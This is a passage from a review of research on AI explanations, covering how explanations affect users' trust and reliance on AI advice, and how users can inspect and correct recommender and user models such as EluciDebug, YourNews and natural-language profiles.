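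Students whose grade matched their expectations trusted the system about equally at all three levels of transparency. Those who got a lower grade than they expected trusted it less, unless they had read how the adjustment worked. Their trust fell again when the explanation also included the individual marks. Kizilcec concluded that designers who want trust should provide neither too little information nor too much.

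That advice makes sense only if trust is the goal. A student who sees that an algorithm lowered the high marks two classmates gave an essay has a reason to complain, and the complaint may be justified. The experiment did not examine whether the disappointed students had received fair grades, so it can't show which level of information left them with the most accurate opinion. The groups were also small, because the 103 students were divided by three levels of information and by whether their grades met their expectations.

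An explanation may raise trust even when it has no content. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a request with no reason, 94% agreed when the person said they were in a rush, and 93% agreed when the person said they had to make copies, which everyone in the queue could have said. For 20 pages, 24% agreed with or without the copying reason, while 42% agreed when the person said they were in a rush.

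Eiband and three colleagues repeated the idea in 2019 with an app that recommends meals. They divided 30 people into groups that saw no explanation, a real explanation, or a "placebic" one. A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but gives no information; for example, it might be that the app chose a meal because its algorithm selected it. Participants reported similar trust after placebic and real explanations.

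With about ten people per group, the study could have missed a sizeable difference between real and placebic (empty) explanations, so it is only weak evidence that content does not matter. It is still a good reason to include a placebic group in other experiments. If a trust score rises by the same amount with an empty explanation, the information in the real one did not cause the rise. The photocopier results also suggest that people examine reasons more carefully when agreeing demands more of them, and accepting a meal suggestion demands little.

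### A weak correlation with trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled the results of 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. They found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), which accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. They call the correlation moderate in the abstract, but "weak", the term they use in the results section for correlations from 0.1 to 0.3, is more accurate.

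The results also vary widely around the average, and about 78% of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. From the spread that Atf and Lewis report, the correlation in a new study could plausibly fall between about 0.01 and 0.38. This range is more informative than the average for a designer considering one particular explanation, and it includes effects too small to notice.

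The analysis has problems. The paper reports its main result as both 0.196 and 0.194, with quite different test statistics. Its rules exclude qualitative studies that reported no statistics, yet it describes 30 of the 90 studies as measuring trust through methods such as interviews and observation. And a correlation may arise because people who already trust a system rate its explanations more favorably.

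Even if this analysis had no flaws, it would not answer the main question, because it does not distinguish deserved trust from misplaced trust. The paper itself recommends that designers focus on making systems trustworthy instead of trying to raise trust directly.

### A visible model and its mistakes

In a 2021 paper, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported preregistered experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, that tested whether explanations improve decisions. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw the weight the model gave to each fact, while others saw only its prediction.

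Participants who saw the two-fact model with its weights were best at predicting its output, but they followed its predictions no more closely than other participants did when doing so would have improved their estimates. The study also included apartments with odd layouts, such as one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far off. Participants who could see the weights corrected these mistakes less than those who saw only the predictions.

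The researchers suspected that information overload made participants overlook the strange number of bathrooms while they were busy with the weights. When a later experiment pointed out the unusual features, the disadvantage of the visible model disappeared. The weights had drawn attention away from the apartment's details, which held the evidence of a mistake. This failure differs from persuasion because the weights did not make people follow the model more in general.

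Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether or not it was correct. Max Schemmer and colleagues pooled experiments of this kind in 2022 and found that people who saw an AI's predictions with explanations did better than people working alone, but no better than people who saw only the predictions.

### Loan decisions with a talking assistant

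*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether a conversation, in which users can ask about whatever puzzles them, explains a model better than a page of weights. In the study, 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They first decided alone, then saw the advice of an AI that was right 70% of the time, and then made a final decision.

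One group received the advice without explanations. The second had a dashboard with five tools, including the weight of each fact, the smallest change that would reverse the advice, and a "what if" form. The third got the same tools through a chatbot that offered questions to click on. The fourth used this chatbot too, but it also drew attention to the facts the participant had named as most important. The last could type anything to a GPT-4 chatbot, which chose the tools to use.

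The researchers scored reliance with Schemmer's two measures, which separate accepting good advice from resisting bad advice.

| Explanation | Switched to the AI when it was right | Kept own right answer when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% | 34 min |
| Chatbot with set questions | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% | 52 min |
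| Same, with the user's own criteria | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% | 62 min |

People given any of the explanations moved towards the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Every group became significantly worse at resisting bad advice, but only the group using the chatbot with set questions became significantly better at accepting good advice. These effects largely cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. All five groups would have done better by copying the AI.

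The GPT-4 chatbot did worst on the measure that matters most for oversight, and its users also had the poorest knowledge of the model it explained. He and colleagues asked participants which three facts had most influenced their decision. The chatbot users' answers matched the model's ranking significantly less well than those of the other groups given explanations. The chatbot users also spent nearly three times as long on the study as participants given no explanations.

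The abstract states that the conversational interface led to better understanding than the dashboard, but the tests showed no significant difference between them. The clearer result was that participants with the dashboard or either of the simpler chatbots rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than participants without explanations did. Across the study, participants who felt they understood the AI better also over-relied on it more. He and colleagues suggest that the interfaces produced an illusion of explanatory depth, which Rozenblit and Keil found in people's understanding of zips and flush toilets. This is plausible, although the experiment did not test for the illusion directly.

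Two details limit the result. With ten loans and an AI that was right 70% of the time, each participant received bad advice only about three times, so individual scores are coarse. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group after registering their plan for the others.

### Fluent text

Language models can now turn almost any chart or list of weights into readable prose, so it is important to know what the prose adds. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of presenting the weights behind an AI's advice. Their 283 participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, saw the AI's prediction, and could then change their answer. The AI was right in 11 cases. One group saw no explanation, while the others saw coloured highlights in the data table, a bar chart, or a written text.

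People changed their minds more often with the text and the chart than with no explanation, but highlights made no significant difference. In the researchers' model, text multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 6.5 for people new to AI, with a very wide confidence interval of 2 to 22. For people with AI experience, the same model implies a factor just under 2.

Reading the text gave newcomers almost no help in telling good advice from bad. Those who read it switched to the AI's advice 77% of the time when the AI was right and they were wrong, and 73% of the time when the AI was wrong and they were right. Experienced participants who read it did somewhat better, switching 51% and 37% of the time in the same two situations.

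Some of the difference between formats may come from a change in how the AI's advice was produced. The groups with highlights and with no explanation took part in a first round, in which the researchers had scripted the advice. The text and chart groups came later and worked with a real model held to the same accuracy. The analysis was also exploratory, because the data turned out to be unsuitable for the original questions.

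The participants were judged unsuitable because of an instruction hidden in the explanation for one case in the second round, which told them to choose the wrong answer. Among people who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because participants were about as accurate as people in an earlier laboratory study. The instruction was in the easiest case, and the AI's advice matched the answer of everyone who saw it. Across the study, people spent about half as long on the AI's advice when it matched their own answer. Spillner and colleagues suspect that people do not study the reasons for a conclusion they have already reached, which is sensible most of the time but leaves them unaware of mistakes they share with the AI.

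Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) report a more favourable result in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* They showed 128 people seven technical charts that explain models for tasks such as credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. Each person saw every chart twice, once without text and once with an explanation by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in random order. The explanations raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and trust in the prediction by 0.26. Perceived understanding rose in all seven cases, and people who seldom used explanation tools gained most. An earlier run with 63 people and explanations by GPT-4o had similar effects.

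The study is good evidence that people like having the text, but it did not test whether they understood anything or made better decisions. The instructions to the language model are a particular problem because Truss and colleagues told it to present the chart as a decision support tool and to include any available figures on improved accuracy. The circuit-board text, for example, ended with a study in which inspectors became much better at finding faults. A sentence like that could raise trust even if the reader had learned nothing from the chart. A comparison group with equally fluent text but no accuracy figures would have separated the effect of the figures from that of the explanation.

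Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with the extra text, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, even though the explanations had six short sections. The text may have saved them time on the chart. They may also have skimmed it, in which case some of its effect came from its mere presence, as with the placebic explanations.

The researchers calculated that perceived understanding accounted for nearly all of the rise in trust. But people gave both ratings about the same page, and a favourable mood could easily raise both. The researchers acknowledge that this analysis cannot establish a cause.

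In an experiment published in 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 308 people a language model's answers to factual questions and measured the decisions they made. Explanations that supported an answer made people rely on it more, whether or not it was correct. But people relied less on incorrect answers when these came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself, since either gave them something to check. Separate studies would be needed to determine whether the reasoning that chatbots display has the same effects.

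### Checking an answer or redoing the task

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets people verify the AI's answer. Most explanations in the experiments above do not allow this. Someone judging a loan application can read that the applicant's credit history raised the score, but no list of weights can verify whether the applicant will repay, because that depends on the future. The same is true of predicting whether a student will drop out. Readers can judge only whether such an explanation sounds reasonable, and if it does, it is likely to persuade them.

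If an AI picks an exit from a maze and draws the route, a person can check the answer by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall. For a hard maze, this is much quicker than solving it. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues used this task in five studies with 731 people, published in 2023. In hard mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's choice of exit. In easy mazes, the route made little difference, since solving the maze was hardly more work than checking the route. Explanations that took more effort to use helped less, and people were more careful when a correct answer earned them more money.

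The researchers conclude that over-reliance is partly a reasonable response to the effort of checking the AI. On this account, participants skipped explanations that supported their own answer because they expected little benefit from reading them. However, the mazes and the AI were artificial, and few tasks at work come with an explanation that anyone can check as easily as a path through a maze.

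Some explanations help people check an AI's output for themselves. In an inspection study quoted by Truss and colleagues, factory workers used an AI that rates circuit boards for faults. A heatmap showing where the AI had found something odd raised the workers' balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on faulty and sound boards, from 88.6% to 96.3%. They found 93% of the faults instead of 82% and were no slower. Workers could look at the marked spot and see whether a component was missing, so they did not have to take the heatmap on trust. In the speech translation study, the transcription helped people with intermediate French in much the same way.

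In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) gave 288 people eight loan applications with different kinds of AI assistance. Lists of feature weights did not improve accuracy, but counterfactuals did, even though participants found them less understandable. A counterfactual may help a person check the AI's decision, since it shows how close the case was and whether a trivial change would have reversed the outcome. But the result is harder to interpret because counterfactuals also made people rely more on the AI when it was right, which persuasion would also do.

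The main results divide as follows.

| Study | Result | Reading it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Herlocker and colleagues; Bilgic and Mooney | Neighbours' ratings sold films and made books look better than they were | Persuasion |
| Cramer and colleagues | Reasons raised acceptance but not trust; opinions tracked performance | Some of each |
| Kizilcec | Explanation restored trust after a low grade; more detail undid this | Unclear, as nobody checked the grades |
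| Eiband and colleagues | Empty reasons earned similar trust to real ones | Persuasion, on thin evidence |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Visible weights made odd cases harder to correct | Neither; overload |
| He and colleagues | People accepted more advice, good and bad | Persuasion |
| Spillner and colleagues | Text moved newcomers whether the AI was right or wrong | Persuasion |
| Truss and colleagues | Text raised perceived understanding and trust | Unclear, with no test of decisions |
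| Kim and colleagues | Explanations raised reliance on all answers; sources lowered it on wrong ones | Both |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues; the circuit-board study | People caught more mistakes when they could check quickly | Checking |

The strongest evidence that explanations persuade users comes from tasks where users had no quick way to check the system's answer, while the evidence that explanations help users check comes from tasks where they did, so the two findings conflict less than they first appear to. Explanations of loan decisions, film recommendations and predictions about people's futures will probably keep persuading users, however well designers write them, unless they point to something users can verify.

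An easy check on an AI's advice helps only if people make it. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before accepting advice, for example by asking for their own answer first or making them wait for the AI's. People over-relied on wrong advice less with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they also liked the designs less. Asking for an answer first is not enough by itself, since participants in both the loan and the dropout experiments had to do that and many still gave up correct answers.

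## Inspecting and correcting what a system has learned

Rejecting bad advice avoids one mistake, but the system will probably give the same advice again unless the user can correct what it has learned. To do that, the user has to find the error, see where it came from, and fix it. A system that stores only its conclusions, such as a score for how much a user likes a series of films, can't show where an error came from because it no longer has the observations behind the score.

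### Storing evidence instead of conclusions

Kay and her colleagues split user modelling into two stages, accretion and resolution. During accretion, the system adds each piece of evidence about the user to a list without drawing a conclusion. Resolution happens only when a program needs information about the user. A separate rule, the resolver, then draws a conclusion from the evidence listed so far.

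Personis, a software framework that follows this design, has one operation for each stage. A program uses "tell" to add evidence, and Personis attaches the time, the program's name and the type of evidence, such as whether the user stated it. A program uses "ask" to request a belief. Personis excludes any evidence that the program is not allowed to access and applies the resolver to the rest.

Suppose Jane's electronic newspaper, Mynews, holds three pieces of evidence about her interest in Flipper films. The first two are like the ratings and orders in Kay's scenario, but the dates, the third item and the weights are made up for this example.

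| Date | Source | Evidence | Suggests | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Jane | Rated a Flipper film 5 out of 5 | Interest (+1) | 3 |
| 20 June | Online film shop | Ordered two more | Interest (+1) | 2 |
| 9 September | Mynews | Closed a Flipper story after four seconds | No interest (−1) | 1 |

One possible resolver uses only the latest evidence and classifies Jane as not interested. Another takes a weighted average, (3 + 2 − 1) / 6 = 0.67 on a scale from −1 to 1, and classifies her as interested. Neither resolver changes the list of evidence, so two programs can get different results from the same evidence.

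If Jane asks "why do you think I like this?", Mynews can answer from the list and the averaging rule: "You rated a Flipper film 5 out of 5 in March, and your film shop reported an order in June. You closed a Flipper story quickly in September, but that counts for less." The explanation is sound because Mynews used the same evidence and rule to form the belief. Mynews can also explain an old front page by leaving out later evidence. In July, for example, the average was 1.

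Jane may notice that the June order was a gift. Without it, the average falls to (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. She would get the same result by forbidding Mynews to use evidence from the film shop. A film guide with access to all the evidence would still calculate 0.67.

But suppose she leaves the evidence alone and tells Mynews that she is not interested. If the resolver gives this statement the same weight as a rating, the average is (3 + 2 − 1 − 3) / 9 = 0.11, so Mynews still rates her as slightly interested. The latest-evidence rule would apply her correction at once, but would change the conclusion again the next time she opened a Flipper story by accident. A designer who wants her correction to last needs a rule that puts her direct statements first, which is possible only because the system records which evidence came from her.

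### Czarkowski and Kay's teaching system

Educational software has long shown people their user models. *Designing Visual Explanations and Learner Controls to Engage Adolescents* (2024) traces this work to the 1990s and "open learner models", which show students how a system models their skills, preferences and progress. A common version was the skillometer, which displayed a student's estimated progress towards each learning goal. In *Learner Control* (2001), Kay called the skillometer a good first step, but she also wanted learners to see the processes behind the estimates.

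She and Marek Czarkowski built a series of teaching systems at the University of Sydney to provide this. In the third, Tutor3, the user model consists only of the student's answers to a short list of questions, such as whether the student wants to learn the material or revise it. Authors mark passages that only some students need, and Tutor3 includes or leaves out each one according to the answers.

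Each adapted page has a link, "How was this page adapted to you?", that lists the answers that affected the page. Another click opens a copy of the page with the included passages in green and the excluded ones in red.

*How to give the user a sense of control* reports a test of Tutor3 in which five people worked through a Unix course as an invented student called Fred, so the researchers knew exactly what each of them should see. Most of the five needed help to find the link. The paper also describes what they believed about the system.

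All five understood that Fred's answers determined what appeared, but one believed they could not influence what appeared, another thought they might be able to but didn't know how, and a third did not realise at first that they could change the answers later. The page of questions they had just completed stated that they could change their profile at any time.

One participant who had not found the explanation changed an answer, went back to the lesson and looked for differences. This showed what Tutor3 had added but not what it had left out. Another participant understood the coloured page but didn't think to use it to predict the effect of a different answer.

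Czarkowski and Kay (2006), in *Giving Learners a Real Sense of Control Over Adaptivity*, concluded that users expect a system to adapt to them but do not expect to be able to control how. This problem is harder to fix than a badly placed link, since people are unlikely to look for a control they don't think exists. The study had five participants, too few to show how common this belief is. But some of them had trouble even with a model made up of a student's own answers, which is about as easy to understand as a user model can be.

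### When editing makes the results worse

People who find the controls may still make bad corrections. Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues studied this in *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (2007) with YourNews, a site that builds a profile from the 100 most important words in the articles a person has opened. The site ranks new articles by how closely their words match the profile.

The profile appears beside the headlines, with important words in larger type. Users can click a word to strike it out, click it again to restore it, or add their own words. The ranking changes immediately after an edit. Users can also point at a headline to see the key words in that article.

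In an earlier study, Annika Waern found that people's edits improved poor profiles but usually harmed good ones. Her participants saw the effects of their edits only when the next batch of news arrived, so Ahn and colleagues expected immediate feedback to help people edit well.

Ten graduate students collected articles for reports on school shootings and contaminated food. Each student used the site with its editable profile for one topic and with the profile hidden for the other.

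| Result | Profile hidden | Profile editable |
|---|---|---|
| Selected articles that were relevant | 87% | 75% |
| Main events covered, school shootings | 78% | 71% |
| Main events covered, contaminated food | 75% | 60% |

The site's recommendations were also less relevant with the editable profile, especially for students who edited a lot. For the topic of school shootings, an average of 94% and 100% of the top 20 articles were relevant for the two students who made no edits. The average was 30% for the student who made the most edits, removing 15 words and adding one.

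Students with poor recommendations have more reason to edit, so this pattern does not prove that the edits made the recommendations worse. The pattern is also based on five students per topic, and it was much weaker for the topic of contaminated food. The comparison between the two versions of the site is better evidence because the researchers randomly assigned students to them.

Ahn and colleagues suggest that some students removed words to get rid of stories they had already read, which YourNews was poor at filtering out. Someone tired of reading that spinach had caused an outbreak might remove "spinach", and would then be less likely to see new developments in the same story. The relevance scores understated the benefit of such edits because they counted a repeated story as a good recommendation. But the students with editable profiles also covered fewer events in their reports, so repetition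 probably doesn't explain all of the harm.

The students did not seem to notice. They rated their experience with the editable profile slightly higher than with the hidden one, though the difference was not statistically significant. Ahn and colleagues suspect that the students could not tell good recommendations from bad. If so, they had no reason to restore a word, and being able to do so was little help. In *NewsMe*, Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky (2007) studied another news system with an editable profile and also concluded that people should use this kind of control with caution.

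Control over keywords can work better in search than in news profiles. Ahn and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which people performed 15% better when they could see and change the words a search system added to their queries. Search may benefit more because a searcher has one immediate goal, while a news profile also has to match future stories.

### Changing one word in a naive Bayes classifier

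When a user moves a misfiled email, the sorting program gets the right answer but not the reason for it. If Alice moves a message from Bob about hockey into her sports folder, the program may learn that messages from Bob belong there. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, proposed that users instead correct the program's explanation of its choice. They built an experimental email sorter, EluciDebug, in which people can change how much each word counts.

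EluciDebug uses a naive Bayes classifier, which calculates a score for each folder and picks the highest. The score is the folder's share of the messages already filed, multiplied by a probability for each word in the new message:

word probability = (*F* + *p*) / (total of *F* + *p* for all words)

Here *F* is the number of times the word occurs in the messages filed in that folder. The number *p* adds imaginary occurrences, normally one per word, so that a word the folder has never contained doesn't reduce the score to zero. When a user drags a word's bar higher, EluciDebug raises *p*.

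Suppose the sorter knows ten words and has two folders, hockey and baseball. Each folder contains five messages in which the ten words occur 40 times in total. Adding the imaginary occurrences makes the denominator 50. A new message about hockey contains "goalie" and "season" once each. The sorter puts it in the baseball folder, so the user raises *p* for "goalie" in hockey from 1 to 11.

| | Baseball | Hockey before | Hockey after |
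|---|---|---|---|
| "goalie" | (0 + 1) / 50 = 0.02 | (1 + 1) / 50 = 0.04 | (1 + 11) / 60 = 0.20 |
| "season" | (11 + 1) / 50 = 0.24 | (4 + 1) / 50 = 0.10 | (4 + 1) / 60 = 0.083 |
| Product | 0.0048 | 0.0040 | 0.0167 |

The folders are the same size, so the program only needs to compare the products. Before the change, it gives hockey a probability of 0.0040 / (0.0040 + 0.0048), or 45%. Afterwards it gives hockey 78% and moves the message. The edit also slightly lowers the weight of "season" in hockey, because the probabilities of all ten words must add up to 1.

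Folder size can reverse the result. If only one filed message in five were about hockey and the word probabilities stayed the same, the scores would be 0.2 × 0.0167 for hockey and 0.8 × 0.0048 for baseball. The probability of hockey would fall to 46%, so the message would go back to the baseball folder.

As the user files more messages, the real counts grow and could make the imaginary ones insignificant. EluciDebug therefore increases *p* as *F* grows, so the user's correction keeps its influence. Jane's statement about Flipper films needs similar protection. Kulesza and colleagues cite research in which people stopped giving feedback to learning thermostats that appeared to ignore it.

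EluciDebug also displays the effects of each edit. Arrows show whether its confidence in each prediction has risen or fallen, and a grey background marks messages that have changed folder. Users can undo any number of changes to the words.

### How people did with EluciDebug

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. Forty used the full version. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word controls, so they could teach it only by filing messages. Both versions began with five hockey and five baseball messages, plus 1,185 unsorted ones. Participants had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

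The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of messages in a folder that belong there with the share of messages belonging there that the program found.

| Average result | Full version | Filing only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages filed | 47 | 182 |
| F1 score, limited set of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 score, all words in the filed messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
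| Understanding, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People with the full version added about 34 words, removed 8 and adjusted the importance of others 18 times. Each of their actions improved the sorter about twice as much as an action in the filing-only group, and they did not report a higher workload.

The filing-only group did better when the researchers recalculated the results using every word in the filed messages. That analysis ignored the other group's word corrections, so it mostly compares filing 182 messages with filing 47. It shows that filing many messages works well when the classifier can use all their words, but it doesn't show how well filing and word corrections would work together.

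The gain in understanding is harder to judge. Kulesza and colleagues showed participants a few example messages and asked how a similar program would classify new ones, and why. Only the group that had used the full version also received a chart of the important words. The gap was largest on words with no obvious connection to the topic, where that group scored 6.8 out of 8 and the other group scored 2.8, but reading the chart during the test could explain some of the difference. Few people in either group understood the effect of folder size, even though the full version showed it in a bar graph.

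EluciDebug's users made good corrections while YourNews's users often made bad ones, and Waern's finding about poor and good profiles may explain much of the difference. EluciDebug started with only ten filed messages, so users could improve it a lot with basic knowledge, such as that goalies play hockey. YourNews already recommended mostly relevant articles when its profile was hidden, which left less room for improvement. The email task also had clear right answers, so people could easily tell when an edit had worked.

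### Feedback on the reasons for a recommendation

An explanation may be true without giving the user a good way to correct the system. Ghazimatin (2023), in *Enhancing Explainability and Scrutability of Recommender Systems*, gives the example of a streaming service that recommends action films because the user has watched others. The user now wants fewer of them, but the explanation doesn't tell her how to change the recommendations.

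Explanations added without access to the recommender's workings can mislead users into changing something that had no effect. Ghazimatin and colleagues therefore developed PRINCE, which finds the smallest set of a user's past actions whose removal would have changed the top recommendation. It might show a reader that one book came first because she had liked two others, and which book would have replaced it. PRINCE works only for recommenders that calculate their results from a network of users and items.

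The recommender system ELIXIR uses people's reactions to explanations to improve later recommendations. Suppose it recommends *Fight Club* to someone and explains that the film resembles three others she liked: *Seven Years in Tibet*, which also stars Brad Pitt, *The Prestige*, which also has a surprise ending, and *Pulp Fiction*, which is also violent. She likes Pitt and surprise endings but hates violence, and enjoyed *Pulp Fiction* for its dark comedy. If she only rejects *Fight Club*, the system can't identify the feature she disliked.

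ELIXIR pairs a recommended film, such as *Fight Club*, with each film used to explain the recommendation, and the user says whether she likes what the two have in common. The system uses her answers to adjust its measure of how similar films are for her. In a user study with films and books, this feedback improved recommendations significantly more than feedback on single items did.

Answering yes or no is much easier than editing a list of 100 words. ELIXIR gives the user more influence over her recommendations, but it stores what it learns as unlabeled numbers, so she can't check whether they reflect her dislike of violence.

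### Is the effort worthwhile?

ELIXIR collects simple ratings because Ghazimatin expected few people to fill in a detailed form about their tastes. A similar objection applies to every design in which users have to inspect or edit a model. In *Learner Control*, Kay acknowledges that the extra choices she proposes might overload learners or distract them from learning, and she cites the large number of preferences in Microsoft Word. She adds that some learners would rather leave control to a teacher, and she calls a control that a learner never uses "bloatware" for that person.

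People made little use of the Sydney systems and of Amazon's page for editing recommendations, which supports her concern. Some people may not even want to read an explanation. Bunt, McGrenere and Conati compared two versions of a system that helps people customise a program's interface, only one of which gave reasons for its suggestions. Many users wanted the reasons and found that version more predictable and easier to understand, but others did not want or need them.

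Kay replies that learners may go for very long periods without taking control, but "when they choose to take control, this should be possible." For example, a student who told Tutor3 in the first week that they wanted to learn the material may want to review it before the exam. The student can change that answer in a few seconds, and without that option they would keep getting the wrong pages.

*Scrutable AIED*, a later chapter on AI in education, includes the effort needed to understand a system in its definition of scrutability, and allows learners to focus on the aspects they care about. People may also try to control a system that gives them no controls. Kay describes an early coaching game, West, in which some players stopped trying to win and made moves just to find out how the program worked.

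Her reply is convincing about how often people should need these controls, but it assumes that people can use them when they need to. They would have to notice the problem, know that a control exists and make the right change. The students using YourNews seem not to have noticed the problem, and some of the people testing Tutor3 did not know they had any control. EluciDebug's users did better, but they had a tutorial and half an hour set aside for the task. None of these experiments followed people in everyday use until something went wrong, which is when Kay expects control to matter most.

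Correcting a system's model is most worthwhile when the user knows something the system can't observe. For example, a customer knows which films they bought as gifts, and a student knows when they have started to revise. Neither has to understand the rest of the model to make a useful correction. Adjusting the weight of a keyword is less clearly worthwhile, because the effect depends on all the other words and the user may predict it wrongly. Designers should therefore make facts and goals easy to correct, and let users preview the effect of changing a weight before they apply it.

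## Editable profiles in plain language and controls on recommendation feeds

EluciDebug and YourNews stored words that their users could read, but most modern recommenders represent each person as an embedding, a list of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until it predicts the person's ratings or clicks well. Matrix factorisation, a simple and common method, gives every user and every film such a list. To predict how much a user will like a film, it multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. If Jane's list were (0.9, −0.4) and a film's were (0.5, 0.25), the score would be 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.35.

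Real lists can contain a thousand or more unlabeled numbers. One number might combine a taste for family films with several other things, so Jane could not find her supposed interest in Flipper films in the list, let alone delete it. She could only watch and rate different films until the numbers changed, without knowing how many that would take.

### From numbers to a paragraph

*On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing the numerical user model with a natural-language profile that the person can read and edit. A program turns the person's history into a summary of limited length. A recommender then ranks items using only that summary, and ranks them again if the person edits it.

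The paper illustrates this with an invented film viewer.

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| History | Liked *The Shawshank Redemption*, *Star Trek* and *Kill Bill*, among others; disliked *The Hangover*, *Saving Private Ryan* and *Memento* |
| Written profile | Likes dramas about unusual characters, science fiction and prison films; dislikes romantic comedies, Second World War films and complicated films |
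| First recommendations | *Mission to Mars*, *The Waterboy*, *The Green Mile*, *Felon* |
| Viewer's edit | Dislikes drunken antics but enjoys refined romantic comedies; dislikes violence unless the cinematography is great; likes positive science fiction |
| New recommendations | *Roman Holiday*, *No Country for Old Men*, *Arrival*, *The Iron Giant* |

The program seems to have inferred from the viewer's dislike of *The Hangover* that they dislike romantic comedies. The viewer can correct this by giving the real reason, and *Roman Holiday* then appears. ELIXIR dealt with a similar ambiguity about *Fight Club*, but without giving the user a readable profile.

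Radlinski and colleagues also tried the ranking step with LaMDA, a large language model. It suggested suitable films for short requests, such as one for funny films about space exploration, though it wrongly described *Se7en* as revealing its killer from the beginning. Such short requests are much simpler than a description of someone's whole taste.

Radlinski and colleagues list several unsolved problems. A longer profile captures more but takes more effort to check. No short text can list every film a person has seen, so the system needs a separate record to avoid recommending those films again. Words are also ambiguous. "Star Wars", for example, may mean one film, a series or a fictional universe. Like the students who used YourNews, users of early filtering systems failed to improve their results by editing their profiles. The researchers suspect that this was partly because those profiles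 used keywords, in which case profiles written in sentences would have a better chance of working.

### A reproduction that found little steering

In *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) built a working version called UPR. A language model summarises a person's past reviews in at most 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). A smaller model, GPT-2, then uses this profile and the name of a film or hotel to predict the person's rating from 1 to 5.

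Five master's students judged 50 profiles from each of two datasets and found about nine in ten relevant to the user but only about three-quarters concise. No one else took part in the tests. To test editing, the researchers had a language model add a new preference to 200 users' profiles. The share of the top ten recommendations that matched the added preference rose for every preference they tried.

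*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, September 2026) confirmed the accuracy results. On a ranking score from 0 to 1, UPR reached 0.945 for films, compared with 0.948 for matrix factorisation. But in this test a recommender only reorders items that each user had already chosen and reviewed. Putting the most popular items first scored 0.898, so the test is not very demanding.

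They then ran a harder test, in which the recommender had to pick out an item the user had liked from 99 others the user had never rated. A matrix factorisation model trained to rank items placed the liked item above about 81% of the others on average, and ranking by popularity alone placed it above 70%. UPR placed it above 54% when given only titles and 51% when also given descriptions. Random guessing would give 50%.

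The edits had little effect on UPR's recommendations. Mamie and van den Bergh replaced a profile about romantic comedies with one about crime and mystery, then had UPR rate 110 films from each of three genres. The average predicted rating for crime films rose from 3.999 to 4.085, but the average for romance films also rose, from 4.096 to 4.155, and remained higher. Crime films' share of the top 50 rose from 28% to 30%, still slightly below the one-third expected from a random selection.

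A simple decomposition of the predicted rating explains why:

predicted rating = user's general level + item's general level + match between the two

Changing a user's general rating level raises or lowers every predicted rating equally, so their order stays the same. Only the match between user and film can move crime films ahead of romance films for someone who prefers crime. In UPR, this match accounted for 16% of the variation in predicted ratings when the model received descriptions and 4% when it received only titles. The researchers conclude that users control "how generously they are modeled rather than what they are recommended."

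The researchers blame the training objective. UPR learned to predict ratings from examples that each paired a person with something that person had chosen. Without examples of items that did not suit someone, the model could do well by learning who rates generously and which items people like. Matrix factorisation, which uses no text, also did poorly on the harder test, at 55%, when trained to predict ratings. This supports their explanation, but they did not train a text-based recommender to rank items, so they have not shown that this would make edits work.

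Their result also does not fully explain the rise in matching items that Ramos and colleagues found. The two teams ran different tests, and the crime-film test used only three short profiles written for it. The result is still a serious warning, because UPR met the requirement that the text be the only information about the user, but the profile was still not a useful control.

### Measuring steerability

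*SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) measures steerability, or how far an edit has its intended effect, as the change in a ranking score. Every film that matches the edited topic is paired with every film that does not, and the score is the share of pairs in which the matching film ranks higher. If two war films rank second and fourth in a list of four, the war film ranks higher in one of the four pairs, so the score is 0.25. If an edit moves them to first and third, the score rises to 0.75, so steerability is +0.5.

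The researchers tested 94 topics, each with ten rating histories from real MovieLens users. A program, rather than the users, added a sentence to each profile asking for more or less of a topic, and a language model then scored 100 films, half of which matched the topic. The table shows the average change in score.

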